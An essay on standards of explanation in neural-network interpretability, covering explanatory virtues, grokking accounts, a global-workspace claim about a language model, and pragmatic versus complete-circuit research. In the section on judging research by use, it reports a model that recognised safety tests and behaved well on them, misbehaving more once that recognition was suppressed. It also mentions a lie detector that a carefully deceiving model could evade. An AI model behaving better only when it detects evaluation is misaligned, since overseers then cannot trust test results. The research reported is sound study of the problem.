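D measures how different the networks are, and d measures how different their explanations are. Researchers choose the four thresholds to suit the context. The first rule is that similar networks should get similar explanations, and the second is that different networks should get different ones. Many saliency methods break the second rule because they give nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. Some also break a version of the first rule for single predictions, because adding a constant to every input can change their maps even when the network's predictions stay the same. LIME and SHAP often give conflicting explanations, so they fail the requirement of agreement.

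Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence when the methods share a fault. LIME and SHAP both assign importance to suppressor variables, so if both highlight a patient's age, a doctor does not have two independent reasons to think that age predicts the disease.

The choice of D also matters, because D sometimes has to take the networks' internals into account. Schuster and Boge allow for such measures, but suggest that a measure of the difference between the networks' output distributions will usually do. A clock network and a pizza network can give almost identical answers, so an output-based measure would treat them as similar, and a method that correctly explained them differently would break the first rule. Schuster and Boge also acknowledge that the evidence so far shows that failing these requirements undermines trust, and that nobody has measured how well passing them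 predicts a correct explanation.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* found that none of four families of methods was falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It asks for explanations to be stable across data as well as across methods. Its main example is a neuron in an English-to-Spanish translation model that is active whenever the model gives a doctor a masculine article. If every doctor in the data is male, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit equally well, though only the first would show a biased assumption. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish the two explanations. In a real case of instability, researchers found a feature for refusing requests by training an autoencoder on text formatted as chat, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary web text from the same model did not reliably recover it. Anyone making a claim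 about "the refusal feature" therefore has to specify which data produced the feature.

### The explanatory virtues

When several explanations survive such tests, researchers still have to choose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose that they compare "explanatory virtues", which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. They take these from four accounts of good explanation:

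| Account | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy, precision, prior probability |
| Kuhnian, after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn | Accuracy, consistency, unification, simplicity, fruitfulness |
| Deutschian, after the physicist David Deutsch | Falsifiability, being hard to vary |
| Nomological, after Hempel's use of laws | Appeal to general laws or principles |

Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data it was built to explain. Precision is how concentrated its predicted probabilities are. An explanation that assigns "Mary" a probability of 99% is more precise than one that assigns "Mary" and "John" 50% each. An explanation that assigns "John" 99% is just as precise as the first but usually wrong.

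Ayonrinde and Jaburi split accuracy into how well an explanation fits each observation separately and how well it connects them, which they call co-explanation. For observations *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, co-explanation is

log [P(*x*₁, *x*₂, … | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × P(*x*₂ | *E*) × …)]

Suppose two attention heads are each active half the time. Under the explanation that they always read the same signal, the probability that both are active on a particular run is ½, compared with ¼ if they are treated as independent. The ratio is 2, so the explanation has one bit of co-explanation when both heads are active. Unification is the average co-explanation one would expect before seeing any data.

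An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that nobody had when it was made. Simplicity can mean several things. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness measures the length of its description, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can conflict. Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with 10 features from a dictionary of about 16.8 million, and another uses 20 features from a dictionary of 1,024. The first description is more parsimonious but less concise. Ignoring the features' strengths, it needs 240 bits, because naming each feature takes 24 bits, while the second needs 200 bits, at 10 bits per feature.

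An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score, log(accuracy) − *k*, where *k* is its complexity. This score penalises special exceptions. Suppose someone saves the three-step account of the Mary sentence by adding a clause about passages that repeat "Mary". If the clause adds 10 bits of complexity and raises log(accuracy) by only 3 bits, the score falls by 7 bits.

### How current methods compare

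Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. Their assessment of methods favours compact proofs, although they do not give any method an overall score. Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to derive guarantees of accuracy from explanations of small networks.

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
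|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs or activations into clusters | Falsifiable, adjustable simplicity | Gives no mechanism, may generalise poorly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Falsifiable, tested on new data, one dictionary for many activations | Easy to vary, few general principles |
| Circuits | Causal, falsifiable, tested by intervention | Little connection between circuits, few general principles |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy, precision and simplicity together | Nobody knows how to apply them usefully to much larger models |

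Explanations based on autoencoders are easy to vary because some features have little effect on the model's output, so researchers can change them freely. They can also enlarge the dictionary or let more features be active without giving a reason. The printout of every multiplication is also easy to vary, because small changes to single weights usually make little difference to its predictions. It also makes no new predictions.

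The table grades which virtues each method encourages, not whether a particular explanation has them. Circuit researchers value accuracy, for example, but Wang and colleagues' circuit fails several tests. The grades are also Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements on a three-level rubric, so they are more useful as a list of neglected aims than as a measurement.

### Which virtues are signs of truth?

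Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each virtue makes an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. Van Fraassen would call many of the virtues pragmatic, meaning that they give someone a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. The virtues differ enough that neither view seems right about all of them.

Accuracy and prior probability are most clearly connected to truth. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an explanation after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. Co-explanation is already part of accuracy, so counting it separately would count the same evidence twice. Precision matters because a precise explanation gains more probability when its predictions succeed. Consistency is necessary for truth but very weak evidence of it, since false explanations are often consistent. Similarly, a falsifiable explanation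 gains support only from the results of tests.

Of the remaining criteria, fruitfulness is the best sign of truth. Nobody can adjust an explanation to fit data that do not yet exist, so success on such data is less likely to come from luck or overfitting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count practical usefulness as fruitfulness, but it is much weaker evidence of truth. The British navy gave sailors lemons against scurvy from the 1790s, as Boge and Mosig recount, but nobody identified vitamin C until the 1930s. In between, the remedy failed whenever people boiled the juice or switched to West Indian limes, and nobody knew why. Similarly, a feature may steer a model well for reasons other than the one its label suggests.

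The requirement that an explanation be hard to vary counts against explanations that someone has patched to fit awkward results. But a very different explanation could still be better, because this test compares an explanation only with slight variations of it. For example, the matrix and coset explanations of networks that combine rearrangements differed so much that small changes to one would not have led anyone to the other.

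Simplicity, unification and general laws are the most doubtful signs of truth here, because training rewards a network for good outputs, and a procedure can produce those without being short or uniform. The evidence favours an account in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using two separate paths, although the schoolbook account seems simpler and more unified because one short procedure covers every sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that these virtues count only when other things are equal, which they are not once researchers have looked inside the model. That is true, but then the virtues carry little weight against even modest causal evidence.

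Simplicity and generality can still be indirect evidence that an explanation is true. A simple explanation has fewer parts that someone could have adjusted to fit the data, which is why linear alignment maps are more informative than arbitrary ones. A law that has held in many networks is more likely to hold in the next one. But simplicity also makes an explanation easier to remember and apply, even when it is false.

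Explanations may also tie on these virtues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an example in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so researchers cannot choose between them using any preference that treats the two alike. It recommends that researchers then report every explanation that fits, not only the one their method happened to find.

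## Does one standard of explanation fit every purpose?

Researchers can compare the virtues of two explanations only if both answer the same question. Circuit researchers mostly ask how a trained network produces its outputs, and the norms for their answers come largely from the philosophy of mechanisms. Other researchers might ask why training produced a particular circuit, or why large networks generalise at all. A good answer to either question may not name any components, in which case researchers couldn't test it by ablation.

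### Four accounts of explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that philosophers' existing accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they apply to anything else. They discuss four accounts, and the last column of this table gives an explanation of each kind for the Mary sentence.

| Account | What an explanation does | Why the model prefers "Mary" |
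|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces the outcome from a law and particular facts | The weights and the input entail it |
| Inductive-statistical | Shows that a statistical law made the outcome probable | The model prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences |
| Causal-mechanical | Traces the causal processes and interactions that led to the outcome | Each layer's activations produced the next layer's |
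| New mechanist | Identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the outcome | Certain heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one |

Erasmus and colleagues illustrate deductive-nomological explanation with a network that classifies images. The premises list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The classification follows from these premises. A bigger network needs more premises, but the deduction is still valid. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes an output harder to understand but never less explainable. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. On this view, Wang and colleagues interpreted an explanation that the weights and the input already supplied.

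The table also shows a weakness in the argument. The 99.3% figure measures only how often the model succeeds, yet it counts as an explanation on the second account. If an output needs to satisfy only one of the four accounts to be explainable, we learn very little from calling it explainable.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez rejects the whole argument as trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, known or unknown, and false if it means a true text that someone can always supply. One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the values in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings of the weights predict equally well. The training data may not determine the weights, but, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* observes, researchers who have the trained network can record every one of them. His point about verification therefore holds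 only for people without that access, such as most users of a commercial model.

His objection about laws is better. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded summaries of particular facts, whereas a list of weights describes one network. The list is more than a summary of past data, because it also determines the output for inputs nobody has tried. But training the same network from another random starting point would give a different list. So the printout of every multiplication is a valid deduction, but it isn't a deductive-nomological explanation by Hempel's standard.

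Páez would stop asking for explanations of networks and ask for understanding instead, which he measures by how successfully someone uses the system.

### Networks as mathematics

Two of the four accounts require causes, and a network may not have any. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that a machine learning model is an abstract object, a specification that many computers can carry out. Causes and effects occur in the computers' chips rather than in the specification, so he thinks explanations of networks resemble explanations in mathematics more than explanations in biology.

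This seems to conflict with the success of interventions. When a researcher overwrites an activation, the output changes, and Woodward treats such a change as the mark of a cause. Buijsman replies that one quantity can depend on another without being its effect. If *y* = 2*x* + 3, then *y* is 5 when *x* is 1 and 11 when *x* is 4, but no event causes the difference. He finds that Woodward's conditions for an intervention still make sense without the word "cause". For example, the overwritten value must no longer depend on whatever normally sets it, and it must affect the output only through the variable in question. Ablating an attention head can meet both conditions.

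Someone who knows that *y* is 11 can work out that *x* is 4, but we don't usually say that a network's output explains its input. Buijsman bases the direction of explanation on the order of computation, since a program uses earlier values to compute later ones. He allows that this order may depend on the order of causes in the computers that run the program.

For most experiments, it doesn't matter whether an explanation is about the network's specification or the computer running it. An activation patching result, for example, supports the same claims about attention heads either way. The distinction matters when hardware fails. If a faulty memory chip changes a weight and the computer prints "the", the explanation has to mention the chip, because the network as specified still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "the".

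Buijsman's proposal is more useful for explanations that cite a constraint. One of his examples is a theorem about fairness in classifiers. Suppose that 30 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men carry a disease, and that a test flags 90% of carriers and clears 80% of everyone else in both groups. It flags 27 + 14 = 41 women but only 9 + 18 = 27 men. In general, if the test finds a share *t* of carriers and clears a share *n* of non-carriers in both groups, the difference between the shares it flags is

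(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*t* + *n* − 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of carriers. This is zero only if the groups have equal shares of carriers or the test is no better than chance. The formula explains why no useful classifier can be equally accurate for carriers and non-carriers in both groups while also flagging both groups equally often. It names no neurons, and opening up the classifier would add nothing to it. Anyone who relies on it does have to check that its assumptions hold for the groups and the classifier in question.

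### Explaining how a network came to be

An explanation can also cite training. Some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Buijsman recounts that researchers traced this to training photographs that mostly showed people with lighter skin, and that a more representative collection reduced the gap. The makeup of the training data explains the gap without a description of any layer. The intervention that supports this explanation is changing the data and retraining the network.

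Explanations by mechanism, training and theory can all address the same phenomenon. In grokking, for example, a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new cases right, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues' modular addition network did. The clock procedure explains how the trained network adds, but not why the network took so long to learn it.

Nanda and colleagues therefore also followed the network through training. The components that carry out the clock procedure grew gradually while the network was still failing on new sums, and its accuracy on those sums jumped as the memorised answers faded. This happened only with some form of regularisation, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

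In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues offered a more abstract account of grokking. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the weights needed for a general procedure don't grow with the number of examples. With enough examples, weight decay should therefore favour the general procedure. They predicted that a network that had grokked would stop generalising if trained further on too few examples, and their experiments confirmed this. The same year, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues described grokking as a change from "lazy" training, in which a network fits the data while hardly changing its initial features, to "rich" training, in which it learns new ones. They produced grokking in a simple network without weight decay.

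*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes four axes for sorting explanations: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. The four accounts of grokking differ on all four axes.

| Account | Level | Analysis | Time | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock procedure | Neurons and frequencies | Taking the network apart and intervening | After training | Networks trained on modular addition |
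| Fading of memorised answers | Groups of components | Measuring components at successive stages | During training | Small networks with regularisation |
| Cheaper general procedure | Whole solutions | Reasoning about costs, then testing predictions | During training | Tasks a network can memorise or solve by a rule |
| Lazy to rich | All the weights together | Mathematics of simplified networks | During training | Many tasks |

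The clock procedure is compatible with the other three accounts because it explains something different. Those three conflict with one another on some points. Kumar and colleagues' network grokked without weight decay, so accounts that rely on weight decay cannot cover every case.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi class Varma and colleagues' account as non-ontic, which excludes it from mechanistic interpretability as they define the field. That is no reason to reject the account. It made a surprising prediction that turned out to be true, which many circuit claims have not done.

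### A physics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues for explanations at the abstract end of this table. It gathers five lines of research: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the learning rate, and patterns that recur across very different networks. It predicts that these will develop into a "learning mechanics", which would play the role of physics in the study of deep learning, while mechanistic interpretability would play the role of biology.

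A theory of this kind could supply the general laws that Páez finds missing from a list of weights. One candidate is a scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power. Like the gas law in Siegel and Craver's example, a scaling law by itself restates the pattern that needs explaining. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* therefore calls for deriving such laws from first principles. It also calls for exact quantitative predictions and a clear statement of where the theory breaks down.

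The theory would describe averages over a whole network, so it could not explain why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John". It is also mostly a forecast so far, and earlier general theories of deep learning have had problems. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that networks generalise because a late phase of training compresses what they store about their inputs. Buijsman cites this as a possible explanation by constraint. But in 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported that networks built from another common type of neuron could generalise well without any such phase, which would mean that generalisation does not depend on compression.

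### A workspace in a language model

Some claims describe the role that part of a network plays without identifying the components that play it. One example draws on global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains something with a similar role. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

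Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for activity that disposes the model to say a particular word. For each layer ℓ they compute

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the residual stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how far a small change in the first would shift the second. The lens averages this derivative over token positions and 1,000 prompts, then converts the result into scores for words. Because of the averaging, a pattern that raises the score of "Spanish" by 1 in every prompt gets a higher average (1) than one that raises it by 50 in a single prompt (0.05). The directions the lens finds make up the "J-space".

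A workspace, as Gurnee and colleagues define it, has five properties: the model can report its contents, bring them to mind on instruction, reason with them and use them flexibly in different tasks, and most of the model's processing happens outside it. They selected the J-space only for the first property, then tested for the others. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space. In another experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and named the franc as the old currency, but it went on writing in Spanish.

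The swap is good evidence for a claim about the J-space's role, because several different tasks used the changed content and routine writing in Spanish did not. General damage to the model would probably have spoiled the Spanish too. However, the lens selects directions by their average effect on later output, so some of the J-space's broad influence on the rest of the model could follow from that selection. The most informative comparison is therefore with directions that affect the output just as strongly but that the lens does not pick out.

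The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, call the finding a landmark but want further tests. In people, a faint image either enters awareness or doesn't, and when it does, brain activity jumps suddenly, which they call ignition. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they suggest showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast. Activity in early layers should rise smoothly, while activity in the J-space should switch on abruptly. They also suggest asking the model to hold two concepts at once, which should interfere with each other if space is limited.

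Gurnee and colleagues added related analyses after seeing a draft of the commentary. When the evidence was ambiguous, early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space soon settled on one reading. The model was somewhat worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind. The J-space can hold about 25 words at once, though these seem to amount to only about six distinct ideas. Human working memory holds three or four items.

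The brain also sustains its workspace with loops of activity, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers only once per token. This difference counts against the claim only if "workspace" means the brain's whole arrangement. Gurnee and colleagues claim only the functional properties, which different structures can share. By Craver's standard, though, their claim is a mechanism sketch, because "broadcast" is a filler term until someone shows which components write to the J-space and which read from it. Dehaene and Naccache are also not neutral, since Anthropic invited their commentary and the result extends their own theory. Tests by scientists who favour rival theories would be stronger evidence than their commentary.

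### Judging research by its use

Neel Nanda wrote in December 2025 that his team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda 2025). The team wants to judge research by its success on proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly, such as making future AI systems safe. It also wants researchers to try the simplest method first.

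Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents the team's own work on sparse autoencoders as a warning. In 2024 the team made its autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but it could not say how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not.

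Its main success comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for harmful behaviour and found a rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and more elaborate methods did no better.

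The 8% does not by itself explain the 0%. Suppose a model behaves well whenever its caution is at least 1, and its caution is the sum of two signals, one for recognising a test and one for the seriousness of the situation. In a test the signals are 1 and 0.5. One steering vector sets the recognition signal to zero, and another subtracts 1 from total caution. Both reduce caution to 0.5, so the model misbehaves. Now take a prompt with no hint of a test, where recognition is already 0 and seriousness is 1.5. The first vector changes nothing, but the second still reduces caution to 0.5 and causes misbehaviour unrelated to tests. Someone who saw only the test results could not tell the vectors apart. Google DeepMind recognises this problem and says researchers must check that an effect is not a side effect of the intervention.

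Even so, a very incomplete explanation was useful here. "The model behaves better partly because it recognises the test" leaves out which attention heads are involved and what procedure they carry out. But the people testing the model needed to know whether the 0% measured how it behaves elsewhere, and if the explanation is true, the 0% did not.

### The case for complete circuits

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The paper compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, which gives a partial picture that can mislead. Gao likens the ambitious approach to using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which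 matters because future systems may differ greatly from current ones.

Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and he admits that the field is far from that. All existing methods score exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. But he reports progress since Wang and colleagues' circuit, which has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao and his colleagues trained new models with very few connections, and can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

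Gao and colleagues also replace everything outside the circuit with its average over general text, rather than over sentences from the same template. This is a harder test because the circuit has to supply the information that a name comes next. The comparison is not quite fair, as Gao partly concedes, because his team built models that are easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing model.

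A reader of Gao's post replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns the answer. If well-supported answers short of proof are enough for the ambitious programme, the reader asked, how does it differ from the pragmatic one?

The programmes overlap. For Google DeepMind, proxy tasks can include predicting the result of an ablation and discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The programmes disagree mainly about where to spend effort. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that demanding a use within ten years discourages such work. Another replied that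 most progress comes from modest steps. Neither comment shows that a tool provides an explanation because it works, or that an explanation is false because nobody has used it.

A useful tool can also fail without warning. Google DeepMind describes a hypothetical lie detector that detects only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The purpose of the work determines how much detail an explanation needs and how large an error is acceptable, but it doesn't affect whether the evidence supports the explanation.

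### Several kinds of explanation

These cases support pluralism, the view that more than one kind of explanation of a network is legitimate. Williams and colleagues treat mechanistic explanation as one kind among several. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) borrows three levels from cognitive science: the problem a system solves, the solution it uses, and how its weights and units carry out that solution.

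The first level can be informative without the others. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. They had expected such a gap because the model had learned to predict probable text. Their explanation covers many other tasks, though it doesn't show what happens inside the model when it decodes the cipher.

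Pluralism can make it too easy to defend a bad explanation. Suppose someone claims that certain heads carry out a procedure, but ablating those heads makes no difference even when nothing compensates for them. They could say they meant the procedure only as a useful description. This would be legitimate if they also gave up every prediction about the heads, but researchers can easily make the stronger claim in an abstract and the weaker one when challenged.

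*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) suggests a remedy by ranking the possible targets of an explanation. A claim may concern a single trained model, the data in a sample, the wider population or causes in the world, and each step requires stronger support. An account of a bank's model may not hold for borrowers in general, and a pattern among borrowers may not explain why they default. The ranking concerns claims about the world, but researchers can apply the same discipline to claims about networks by naming the kind of explanation before they run the test, so that they can't change it to suit the result.

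Researchers can also use different kinds of explanation to check one another. For example, if grokking happens because memorised answers fade, a half-trained network should contain both the memorised answers and the beginnings of the clock procedure. Finding only one would be evidence against this account of training, even though the account does not describe the trained network's mechanism.
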